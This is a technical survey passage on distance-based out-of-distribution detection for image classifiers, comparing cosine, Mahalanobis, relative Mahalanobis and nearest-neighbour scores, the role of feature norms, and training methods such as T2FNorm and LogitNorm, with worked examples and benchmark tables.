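The Euclidean distance weights every direction equally. The cosine depends only on the angle between $z$ and a class mean, so lengthening $z$ doesn't change it.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed the cosine score under the name Class Typical Matching. They started from the maximum logit, kept only the angle between $z$ and the class weight vector $w_k$, and then replaced $w_k$ with the class mean $\mu_k$. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, this replacement raised the average AUROC from 0.750 to 0.891. On CIFAR-10 it raised the AUROC from 0.944 to 0.964. The gain may arise because $\mu_k$ is the centre of the class's features, while $w_k$ only has to separate that class from the others.

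### The Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the features of a class vary widely along one direction and hardly at all along another. A deviation of a given size is then ordinary in the first direction and remarkable in the second. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by rescaling each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into an OOD score, which takes four steps:

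1. Compute the mean $\mu_k$ of every class.
2. Subtract from each of the $N$ training vectors $z_i$ the mean of its own class $y_i$, and compute one covariance matrix from all the residuals $\tilde z_i$ together:
$$\tilde z_i = z_i - \mu_{y_i}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde z_i\,\tilde z_i^\top.$$
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each class:
$$M_k(z) = (z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z - \mu_k).$$
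4. Keep the smallest: $S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_k M_k(z)$.

If the features are uncorrelated, $M_k(z)$ is the sum of squared differences from the class mean, each divided by that feature's variance.

Suppose two equally large classes have means (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and both have variance 1 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. The point (0, 2) is 4 away from each mean in the first feature and 2 away in the second, so its squared distance from each mean is $16/1 + 4/0.25 = 32$.

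| Point | Norm | Euclidean distance | Largest cosine | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 32 |
| (8, 0) | 8 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

The point (8, 0) is the most familiar of the three by norm but an outlier by Mahalanobis distance, lying four standard deviations beyond the nearest class mean. Its cosine score is the same as that of (3, 0), because both vectors point straight at a class. The point (0, 2) is the least familiar by both norm and distance, so those two scores conflict only over (8, 0).

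### Gaussian classes with one shared covariance

The Mahalanobis score rests on two assumptions: the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and all classes have the same covariance. If both hold, the logarithm of a class's density at $z$ is $-\tfrac12 M_k(z)$ plus a constant. Expanding the square gives

$$-\tfrac12 M_k(z) = \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k \;-\; \tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z.$$

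When the classes are equally common, the first two terms form an ordinary logit with weight vector $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$ and a fixed offset. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The Mahalanobis score keeps this term, so it can reject (8, 0) even though a softmax classifier would assign that point to the first class with near certainty.

Lee and colleagues used this link to argue that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian. Gaussian classes do lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on features that aren't Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also showed that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the softmax. This result is weaker support than it seems, because OOD detection depends on the shared term, which cancels when classes are compared.

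Direct tests mostly contradict the assumptions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a statistical test of normality to each class's features and rejected the Gaussian assumption. With thousands of examples, such a test can reject normality because of harmless deviations, so the size of the deviations matters more. Müller and Hein compared two strong ImageNet models. In a SwinV2-B, the features had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the variances of individual classes differed widely from the shared ones, with a mean squared relative deviation of 0.26. In a ViT-B16 trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation, the features were close to Gaussian and the deviation was 0.05. The Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO with the SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the ViT, although the SwinV2-B was the more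 accurate classifier.

A poor shared covariance also spreads false alarms unevenly across classes. In Müller and Hein's SwinV2-B, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the wrongly rejected images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes.

### Estimating a large covariance from few examples

A covariance matrix for $d$ features has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries, or about 2.1 million for 2,048 features. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, which is one reason to pool all classes into a single estimate. Pooling helps less when there are few classes, because a two-class task has a fifth as many images to pool as a ten-class task with the same number of images per class.

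The residuals can span at most $N - K$ directions. If $d$ is larger than that, some directions have an estimated variance of zero and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal, such as the $10^{-5}$ in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026). A direction with zero estimated variance then gets a weight of 100,000, so a tiny deviation along it can dominate the distance. A much larger constant avoids this but makes the score behave more like the Euclidean distance.

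Even an invertible covariance estimate can be poor. The average squared distance of the training examples to their own mean is always exactly $d$, the number of features, because the estimate is fitted to those examples. For new examples from the same Gaussian class, the average is about $dn/(n - d - 2)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 2,000 features and 5,000 training examples, the average is 2,000 for the training examples and roughly 3,300 for new ones. A threshold set on training distances would reject nearly every new ID input, so developers need held-out ID data to set it.

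Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated this setting in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. When they moved the OOD data 8 standard deviations from the class mean, its distances overlapped almost completely with those of new ID data. Raising the number of training examples to 50,000 separated the two better. Estimation error is only part of the problem, because even with an exactly known covariance, the ordinary variation summed over 2,000 directions would limit the AUROC for such a shift to about 0.76.

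They also simulated a two-class task with 2,000 features and 1,000 training examples per class. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell to about 0.5. The AUROC of the local outlier factor, which compares the density of training data around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 0.8. This case is extreme because the residuals span at most 1,998 of the 2,000 directions. The gap between the two methods narrowed with 10,000 examples per class.

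Simpler covariances need fewer examples. One can estimate only the variance of each feature and ignore correlations, or drop the covariance altogether and use the Euclidean distance. Maciejewski and colleagues compared these options on a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100, and measured these AUROCs:

| ID and OOD data | Euclidean | Variances only | Shared covariance | One covariance per class |
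|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.694 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.752 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.813 |

No version is best throughout, but in both near-OOD rows the shared covariance comes last and the plain Euclidean distance first.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

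*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for this weakness. The squared distance is a sum of terms $a_i^2/\lambda_i$, one for each uncorrelated direction of $\Sigma$, where $a_i$ is the deviation from the class mean along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance there. Under the Gaussian model, each term averages 1 for an ID input. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images were further from the class means than ID images along the 120 directions with the largest variance, but about equally far along the rest. The remaining directions made up much of the total and masked the difference along the first 120.

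Their remedy subtracts a background distance. They compute the mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ of all training features, ignoring the labels, and define

$$R_k(z) = M_k(z) - M_0(z), \qquad M_0(z) = (z - \mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z - \mu_0), \qquad S_{\text{RMD}}(x) = -\min_k R_k(z).$$

The class model and the background model are nearly identical in directions where all classes look the same, so their contributions cancel there, and the score comes mostly from the directions that distinguish the classes. Ren and colleagues expected this to matter most for near-OOD inputs, which share most of their features with the training data.

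They illustrated the idea with two simulated classes in 1,024 dimensions. The class means were −1 and 1 in the first dimension and equal in all others, and the standard deviation was 0.25 throughout. The OOD inputs had means of −3 and 3 in the first dimension, which adds about 64 to the squared distance. The other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45, and this variation often hides the shift. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.83, and the relative version separated the OOD inputs from the known classes perfectly.

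On real data, the gain from using the relative distance depended on the network. For a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810, though the maximum softmax probability reached 0.801. For a pretrained language model before fine-tuning on the task, it raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar user requests from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning, the plain distance was slightly better, at 0.979 against 0.976. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish the classes, which leaves little for the relative distance to subtract.

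Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found the same dependence on ImageNet. The relative distance usually did better, most clearly for models without fine-tuning on ImageNet. But they also found that low-variance directions can carry signal. In one pretrained vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score worked best when they used mainly those directions, so discarding them by rule would have removed that signal.

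### Distance to the nearest training examples

Sun and colleagues avoid both the Gaussian assumption and the covariance. They store the feature vector of every training image after dividing it by its length, sort the stored vectors by their distance to the new input, and take the distance to the $k$-th nearest:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\|\hat z - \hat z_{(k)}\|_2, \qquad \hat z = z/\|z\|_2.$$

Here $k$ is a number of neighbours, not a class. "Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" uses $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, chosen on validation data from values between 1 and 5,000. The method doesn't use the labels, so it can handle a class whose features form several clusters or a curved shape. But the detector has to store and search the training features, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs only the class means and one covariance matrix.

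Unusual training images can make the nearest-neighbour score less reliable. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Liu, Wu and colleagues found that training features far from the overall mean tended to be closer to near-OOD images than to ID images. Clipping each coordinate of the stored features to a typical range lowered the score's FPR95 by 5.65 points on iNaturalist. They class iNaturalist as near-OOD, but it is listed as far-OOD in OpenOOD v1.5.

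Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, brought the labels back in. Let $r(x)$ be the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example of any class, $r_c(x)$ the distance to the $k$-th nearest example of class $c$, and $c^*$ the class for which $r_c(x)$ is smallest. With the sign flipped so that higher means more ID-like, their score is

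$$S_{k\text{NN}+}(x) = -\Big[r(x) + r_{c^*}(x) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq c^*} r_c(x)\Big].$$

These distances are between logit vectors rather than feature vectors. The last term makes an input look more familiar if it is far from the other classes. Suppose there are two classes, and two inputs are each 6 away from their nearest class. If the first input is also 6 away from its other class and the second is 14 away, the bracket is 6 for the first and −2 for the second. An input that falls between classes therefore scores as less familiar than one that overshoots a class, as (8, 0) does in the earlier example.

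For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on only 5,000 images, the extra terms raised the average AUROC from 0.818 to 0.903. The maximum logit of the same network reached 0.907, so on this test the labels mainly made up for the weakness of nearest-neighbour distances between logits.

### What the labels contribute with two classes or one

All of these scores except the plain nearest-neighbour distance use class labels, but the number of classes affects them differently.

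| Score | What the labels determine | With two classes | With one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, cosine | The class means | The nearer of two means | One overall mean |
| Mahalanobis | The class means and shared covariance | Two means, all directions still count | Identical to the label-free distance $M_0$ |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Which directions survive the subtraction | At most one direction | Always 0 |
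| $k$-th nearest neighbour | Nothing | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Class-conditional neighbour | Which classes are near and far | Near distance against far distance | Undefined, because it divides by $K-1$ |

Class labels help the Mahalanobis distance identify unusual points that lie between classes. In the two-class example, the point (0, 0) is midway between the classes, where hardly any training features occur, and its squared distance to either class is 16. Without labels, the distance is measured from the overall mean, which is also (0, 0), so the point gets a distance of zero and is rated as familiar as possible. Ren and colleagues found that the label-free distance performed close to chance for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.529.

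For the relative distance, two classes are a much tighter limit. The total covariance is the shared covariance plus the spread of the class means:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}(\mu_k - \mu_0)(\mu_k - \mu_0)^\top.$$

The added part covers at most $K - 1$ directions. If we rescale the features so that $\Sigma$ becomes the identity matrix, $M_k$ and $M_0$ agree in every direction perpendicular to these, so the subtraction removes those perpendicular directions. A thousand classes can leave up to 999 directions, while two classes leave only the axis through both class means.

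In the example, $\Sigma_0$ has variances of 17 and 0.25, and the relative distances of (3, 0), (0, 2) and (8, 0) are 0.5, 16 and 12.2. These still look sensible, but the point (4, 10), whose squared Mahalanobis distance is 400, has a relative distance of −0.94, the same as that of the class mean (4, 0).

Relative distance worked so well in the two-class simulation by Ren and colleagues because they moved the OOD inputs only along this axis. If they had moved them along any of the other 1,023 dimensions, detection by relative distance would have stayed near chance, however large the shift.

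### How the distances rank now

Early comparisons favoured simple distances over Mahalanobis. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 29.2% for the nearest-neighbour score and 37.9% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis was much better on house numbers, at 9.2% against 28.0%, but much worse on Places365, at 83.5% against 47.8%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Nguyen and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 87.4% for Mahalanobis, 54.3% for nearest neighbours and 38.9% for the cosine to the class means.

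Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 ImageNet models in 2025 changed the order. Their average FPR95 figures, together with four of the individual models, are:

| Model | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models | 48.9% | 42.5% | 41.8% |
| ResNet50 | 67.8% | 49.5% | 62.5% |
| ResNet50, contrastive training | 47.0% | 95.5% | 90.2% |
| SwinV2-B, larger pretraining set | 40.0% | 41.6% | 36.9% |
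| ViT-L16, larger pretraining set | 50.6% | 21.0% | 25.2% |

Mahalanobis beat the nearest-neighbour score on 35 of the 44 models, and the relative version beat plain Mahalanobis on 29. But between the two ResNet50 models, changing only the training method turned Mahalanobis from the best of the three distances into one that accepts nearly every OOD image. Normalising the features lowers the two Mahalanobis averages to 34.9% and 38.9%, which puts the plain version ahead.

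The relative distance helps on near-OOD data, as Ren and colleagues intended. For the three models whose results Müller and Hein break down by dataset in their main comparison, it lowered the average FPR95 on NINCO from 47.0% to 41.2%, but raised it on the iNaturalist plants from 3.5% to 3.8%. Changing the covariance can also help. With a ResNet-18, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) raised the average near-OOD AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 0.688 to 0.798.

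A model's accuracy does not reliably predict which distance will work. Janiak and colleagues found that models more than ten points apart in accuracy could be equally good at detection. They predicted the performance of the Mahalanobis scores much better by combining how tightly the features of each class cluster with how many directions those features vary in locally.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier reached a similar conclusion in 2026 for a wider range of scores. In convolutional networks, cosine similarity to the class means became more competitive as the OOD data moved further from the training classes, while logit scores such as energy did best on near-OOD data. In fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores measured how much of a feature vector cannot be reconstructed from the main directions of the training features. Scores based on class means did best in networks close to neural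 collapse, where the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean.

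## Removing or controlling the norm

The most direct way to find out how a feature vector's length affects a distance score is to remove that length. Müller and Hein did this in 2025 with Mahalanobis++, which divides every training and test feature vector by its L2 norm. It then estimates the class means and shared covariance from the normalized training vectors and computes the Mahalanobis distance as usual. The method has nothing to tune, and it lowered the average FPR95 of their 44 ImageNet models from 42.5% to 34.9%.

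### How length distorts the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a Gaussian cloud. In a space with many dimensions, the vectors in such a cloud all have nearly the same length. If $z$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its squared norm has

$$\text{mean} = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|_2^2, \qquad \text{variance} = 2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2) + 4\mu^\top\Sigma\mu.$$

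With 1,024 uncorrelated features of mean 0 and variance 1, the squared norm averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the norm is about 32, give or take 2%.

Müller and Hein compared this prediction with the norms in their SwinV2-B. Vectors they drew from the fitted Gaussians had norms that hardly varied within each class. The norms of the real training features had heavy tails, and their averages differed widely between classes. On both ID and OOD test images, the distance closely followed the norm, with longer vectors getting larger distances.

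A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a class mean has length 40. Features vary along the mean's direction with a standard deviation of 10, and along each of 900 perpendicular directions with a standard deviation of 1. A typical ID vector then has a component of 40 along the mean and a perpendicular part of length 30, and its squared distance is about 900. A threshold of about 970 accepts 95% of ID inputs. Now take an OOD vector with components 20 and 40, and change only its length:

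| Vector | Along the mean | Perpendicular part | Length | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ID | 40 | 30 | 50 | 900 |
| OOD, doubled | 40 | 80 | 89 | 6,400 |
| OOD, original | 20 | 40 | 45 | 1,604 |
| OOD, 70% of original | 14 | 28 | 31 | 791 |
| OOD, shrunk to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Most of the distance comes from the many perpendicular directions, and that part grows with the square of the vector's length. At 70% of its original length, the OOD vector appears more in-distribution than a typical ID vector. But its direction is unchanged, and the perpendicular part makes up 89% of its length in every row except the last, compared with 60% for the typical ID vector. Dividing by the norm makes the three nonzero OOD vectors identical, and the resulting vector points away from the class.

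Müller and Hein ran this test on the SwinV2-B by multiplying the features of every NINCO image by a common factor and leaving the ID features unchanged. When they doubled the OOD features, the detector produced no false positives. When they halved them or multiplied them by zero, it classified every OOD image as in-distribution. The zero case means that the origin counted as in-distribution, although one would expect it to lie outside tight clusters around the class means.

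Normalising brought the model closer to the Gaussian assumptions. The mean squared relative deviation of the class variances from the shared variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The ID images that the detector wrongly rejected came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634, so false alarms were spread a little more evenly.

### What normalising gains and what it costs

Normalising lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 models. The table lists some of the largest gains and all three exceptions.

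| Model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, larger pretraining set | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg2" fine-tuning | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg", larger pretraining set | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L16, "augreg", larger pretraining set | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| ResNet50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |

On NINCO alone the average fell further, from 53.8% to 42.9%, so contamination in the other test sets can't explain the gain. Mahalanobis++ also beat the nearest-neighbour score on all 44 models. That score normalises its features too, so the shared covariance must still help after length is removed. Normalising helped the relative Mahalanobis distance less, lowering its average by 2.9 points.

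The most striking improvement was on inputs that should be easy to detect. Bitterwolf and colleagues had assembled 17 sets of synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours, as basic checks on a detector. Müller and Hein counted a check as failed if FPR95 was 10% or more. The Mahalanobis score failed 10 of the 17 checks on a SwinV2 model, 5 on a ConvNeXtV2 and 14 on a vision transformer with CLIP pretraining. After normalisation, all three models passed every check. A plain black image contains little for the network to respond to, so its feature vector is often short, which makes the raw Mahalanobis distance small, as it is for familiar images.

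The two exceptions among the vision transformers are the ViT-B16 whose features were already close to Gaussian and a larger model trained with the same recipe, augreg. Müller and Hein explain that normalising has little to correct in these models, whose feature norms vary little. In the ViT-B16, the norm also shows no correlation with the Mahalanobis score, and normalising left the deviation of the class variances unchanged.

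The augreg2 model in the table makes this explanation more convincing. It was fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint as the augreg ViT-B16, but with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It is slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%), yet its norms vary widely, its raw Mahalanobis score has twice the FPR95 of the augreg model's, and normalising helps it a great deal. Evidently, differences in fine-tuning alone can determine whether the norm is a problem.

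The augreg models' feature norms differ little, which explains why normalising doesn't help these models, but not why it makes them worse by almost three points. The small differences presumably carried some useful signal, which normalising removed.

On the plain ResNet50, by contrast, normalising improved near-OOD FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% but worsened far-OOD FPR95 from 32.2% to 43.0%. A ResNet101 also improved on near-OOD and worsened on far-OOD, where FPR95 rose from 27.7% to 33.4%, although its overall average still improved. In these networks, the feature norm apparently helped the raw distance separate out obviously foreign images, and removing it helped only on the harder ones.

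### Dividing by part of the norm

If length carries both distortion and signal, removing all of it may be too much. Janiak and colleagues divide by a power of the norm instead:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|_2^{\beta}}, \qquad \|\phi_\beta(z)\|_2 = \|z\|_2^{1-\beta}.$$

Changing $\beta$ affects the lengths of the feature vectors but not their directions. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ normalises them fully. With $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of length 4 and 16 become vectors of length 2 and 4, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a twofold one. A negative $\beta$ increases the differences in length, and a $\beta$ above 1 reverses the order of the lengths.

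When Janiak and colleagues looked up the best $\beta$ with the help of OOD data, it varied widely between models and between OOD sets. A developer has no such data, so they choose $\beta$ from ID features alone:

1. Transform held-out ID features with each $\beta$ on a grid from −2 to 2.
2. Estimate the local dimension $m(\beta)$, roughly the number of directions in which features vary within a small neighbourhood. For each vector, let $r_j$ be the distance to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. The estimate is $-\big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log(r_j/r_k)\big]^{-1}$ with $k = 50$, averaged over all vectors.
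3. Sort the variances of the within-class covariance from largest to smallest, fit a straight line to their logarithms, and call its slope $s(\beta)$. A steep slope means that a few directions hold most of the variation.
4. Compute $P(\beta) = m(\beta)\,|s(\beta)|$, average its values at the two ends of the grid, and pick the $\beta$ in between whose $P(\beta)$ differs most from that average.

For most models $P$ rises and then falls, and the rule picks the maximum. For some it falls and then rises, and the rule picks the minimum. Picking the maximum within a model is awkward for the theory, because across models a low $P$ goes with good detection. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison across models need not determine the best $\beta$ within one. They connect the rule to how much the logarithm of the distance varies over ID inputs. This link is loose, since a fitted formula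 using $m$, $s$ and a third quantity followed that variation with a median rank correlation of 0.54, so the rule is best judged by its results.

Choosing $\beta$ lowered FPR95 modestly on average. Over 12 pretrained models, the average was 37.2% with raw features, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. For the relative distance, the figures were 37.2%, 36.1% and 35.8%. The main benefit was avoiding the harm that full normalisation can do. Full normalisation raised the FPR95 of one large vision transformer from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen $\beta$ left it at 25.3%. For a CLIP model, full normalisation lowered FPR95 from 33.5% to 27.8%, and the chosen $\beta$ lowered it further, to 26.4%.

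### Density estimates without the Gaussian assumption

Müller and Hein's diagnosis blames a poor Gaussian fit, so a more flexible model of the features might cope with raw lengths. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, tried one. A normalising flow is an invertible neural network $g$ that learns to turn the training features into a standard Gaussian. Because it is invertible, it assigns every feature vector an exact density,

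$$p(z) = q(g(z))\,\left|\det\frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\right|,$$

where $q$ is the Gaussian density and the determinant corrects for how much $g$ stretches space around $z$. The score is $\log p(z)$. It needs no class labels, and the classifier stays frozen. ("Normalising" in the name refers to the Gaussian target and has nothing to do with dividing by the norm.)

Cook and colleagues trained flows on raw and on normalised features and measured these AUROCs:

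| Classifier | OOD data | Raw features | Normalised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.856 | 0.965 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.577 | 0.859 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet-1K | Textures | 0.870 | 0.982 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist | 0.498 | 0.818 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet-1K | Textures | 0.879 | 0.929 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet-1K | Places | 0.796 | 0.770 |

Normalising the features helped by a wide margin on both ResNets. On the Swin-T, it helped on two of the four OOD sets and hurt slightly on the other two, Places and SUN, which both contain scenes. Even with normalised features, the flow wasn't a good detector everywhere. On the ResNet50, it scored 0.818 on iNaturalist, well below energy's 0.906.

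Cook and colleagues point out that a density model scores any rare feature vector as more likely to be out-of-distribution, including an unusually long one. But very long vectors often come from very clear images. A perfect photograph of a cat may get a low density because the classifier responds to it so strongly. If that is right, a better density model wouldn't solve the problem, because long vectors really are rare.

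The experiment can't fully separate this from a poor fit, because each flow was trained for only one pass through the data. Training was kept short on purpose because more of it could hurt detection. In one run, the AUROC fell from 0.961 after the first pass to 0.844 after a thousand.

### Normalising in training and scoring with the raw norm

All the methods so far use the network as it was trained. One can also change the training so that the feature norm becomes more useful for detection.

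Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, add two lines of code to an ordinary classifier. During training, the network divides $z$ by its norm before passing it to the output layer. At test time, the detector uses the norm of $z$ before the division as its score.

A network can produce informative feature norms even when features are divided by their norm before they reach the classifier. To explain this, Haas and colleagues start with networks trained without the division. As a network approaches neural collapse, its class means also move toward equal distances from their common centre, so ID norms become more alike. They suspect that the network becomes insensitive to its input and gives nearly every image the same norm. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 without the division, photographs, house numbers, scrambled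 photographs and pure noise did have almost the same average norm. This doesn't happen in every network, since the L1 norm was a good score in the ResNet-18 that Park and colleagues trained for 800 passes with ordinary cross-entropy.

With the division in place, the loss no longer depends on length, so its gradient $g$ has no component along $z$:

$$L\!\left(\frac{cz}{\|cz\|_2}\right) = L\!\left(\frac{z}{\|z\|_2}\right) \text{ for all } c > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g \cdot z = 0.$$

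A step of size $\eta$ against the gradient is then perpendicular to $z$, so by Pythagoras the new length is $\sqrt{\|z\|_2^2 + \eta^2\|g\|_2^2}$, which is never less than the old length. For example, a vector of length 3 that moves sideways by 1 has length about 3.16 afterward. Features that training has moved a lot should therefore end up long. Haas and colleagues add that the largest updates go to patterns that many images share, so a long vector indicates an image made of common patterns.

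To check the first half of this account, they grouped training images by their final norm. The longest vectors had moved most during training, while the ordinary network showed no such relation. They present the link to common patterns as speculation. The account would also help explain the norm gap in networks trained with a cosine loss, such as those of Shalev and colleagues, where the loss doesn't reward length either.

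For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the norm's AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.778 to 0.974, while classification accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.6%. The ResNet50 results cover three training sets:

| ID dataset | Classes | SVHN as OOD: ordinary, normalised | Other photographs as OOD: ordinary, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.858, 0.986 | 0.777, 0.904 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.830, 0.911 | 0.732, 0.771 |
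| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.685, 0.859 | 0.662, 0.648 |

The "other photographs" are CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 again. The gain on house numbers is large throughout, but the gain on photographs shrinks and then disappears as the number of classes grows. The datasets also differ in difficulty and the networks in training time, so we can't attribute this to the number of classes alone. On TinyImageNet, normalising lowered the ResNet50's test accuracy from an already low 52.5% to 49.1%.

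In *T2FNorm*, Regmi and colleagues independently proposed nearly the same training. Their network also divides the normalised vector by a fixed temperature of 0.1, which puts all training features on a sphere of radius 10. For OOD scoring, they skip the normalisation but keep the temperature, then compute an ordinary logit score such as MSP or energy from the output layer, so the norm affects the score through the logits. They compared the method with plain cross-entropy and with LogitNorm, which normalises the logits instead of the features, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The FPR95 figures are averages over nine OOD sets.

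| Training | Mean ID norm | Mean OOD norm | ID norm divided by OOD norm | FPR95 with MSP | FPR95 with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 | 53.4% | 37.7% |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 | 22.1% | 37.0% |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 | 19.7% | 17.9% |

After training with T2FNorm, ID vectors were six times as long as OOD vectors, compared with 13% longer after ordinary training. The benefit was again smaller with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, where FPR95 with MSP fell from 78.9% to 68.2%.

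The measured norms are hard to reconcile with the Pythagoras argument. T2FNorm made ID vectors much shorter than ordinary training did, whereas in the networks of Haas and colleagues they grew longer. Weight decay may have outweighed the sideways growth in one set-up but not in the other. Both methods still produced ID vectors much longer than OOD ones, and detection requires only that relative difference.

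### Normalising the logits

LogitNorm (2022) normalizes the logits rather than the features. It replaces the logits $f$ in the cross-entropy loss with $f/(\tau\|f\|_2)$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. The network then can't lower its loss by scaling up all its logits together, which removes one cause of overconfidence.

LogitNorm works better with some scores than others. In the table above, it improves MSP greatly and energy hardly at all. Regmi and colleagues found that it made energy worse on a DenseNet, raising FPR95 from 30.3% to 73.9%. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, attribute such failures to the features, which in their LogitNorm network clustered near the origin and varied in only a few directions. This leaves less information for other scores to use.

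Their argument begins with a bound that ties the norm of the logits to the norm of the features:

$$\sigma_{\min}\|z\|_2 - \|b\|_2 \;\leq\; \|f\|_2 \;\leq\; \sigma_{\max}\|z\|_2 + \|b\|_2,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values of the output layer's weights. The lower half can't hold for every vector when there are more features than classes, unless $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero. A vector at right angles to all the class weights has only the offsets as its logits, however long it is. But in the trained networks that Ding and colleagues measured, the two norms were close to proportional, so dividing by one is much like dividing by the other.

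They then replace the norm, which is a distance to the origin, with a distance to the decision boundaries. If $a$ is the predicted class, their extended version (ELogitNorm) divides the logits by

$$D(z) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq a}\frac{|(w_a - w_i)\cdot z + b_a - b_i|}{\|w_a - w_i\|_2}.$$

Each term is the distance from $z$ to the boundary between class $a$ and class $i$. The norm is zero only at the origin, whereas $D$ is zero wherever all these boundaries meet. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they meet in a 503-dimensional set, so features can have a small divisor without all being near one point.

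On ImageNet-1K, with MSP as the score, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 and measured these AUROCs:

| Training | SSB-hard | NINCO | Far-OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.721 | 0.800 | 0.852 |
| LogitNorm | 0.675 | 0.817 | 0.915 |
| ELogitNorm | 0.705 | 0.832 | 0.932 |

Both methods help most on far-OOD images. On SSB-hard both are worse than plain cross-entropy, though that set contains many images of known classes.

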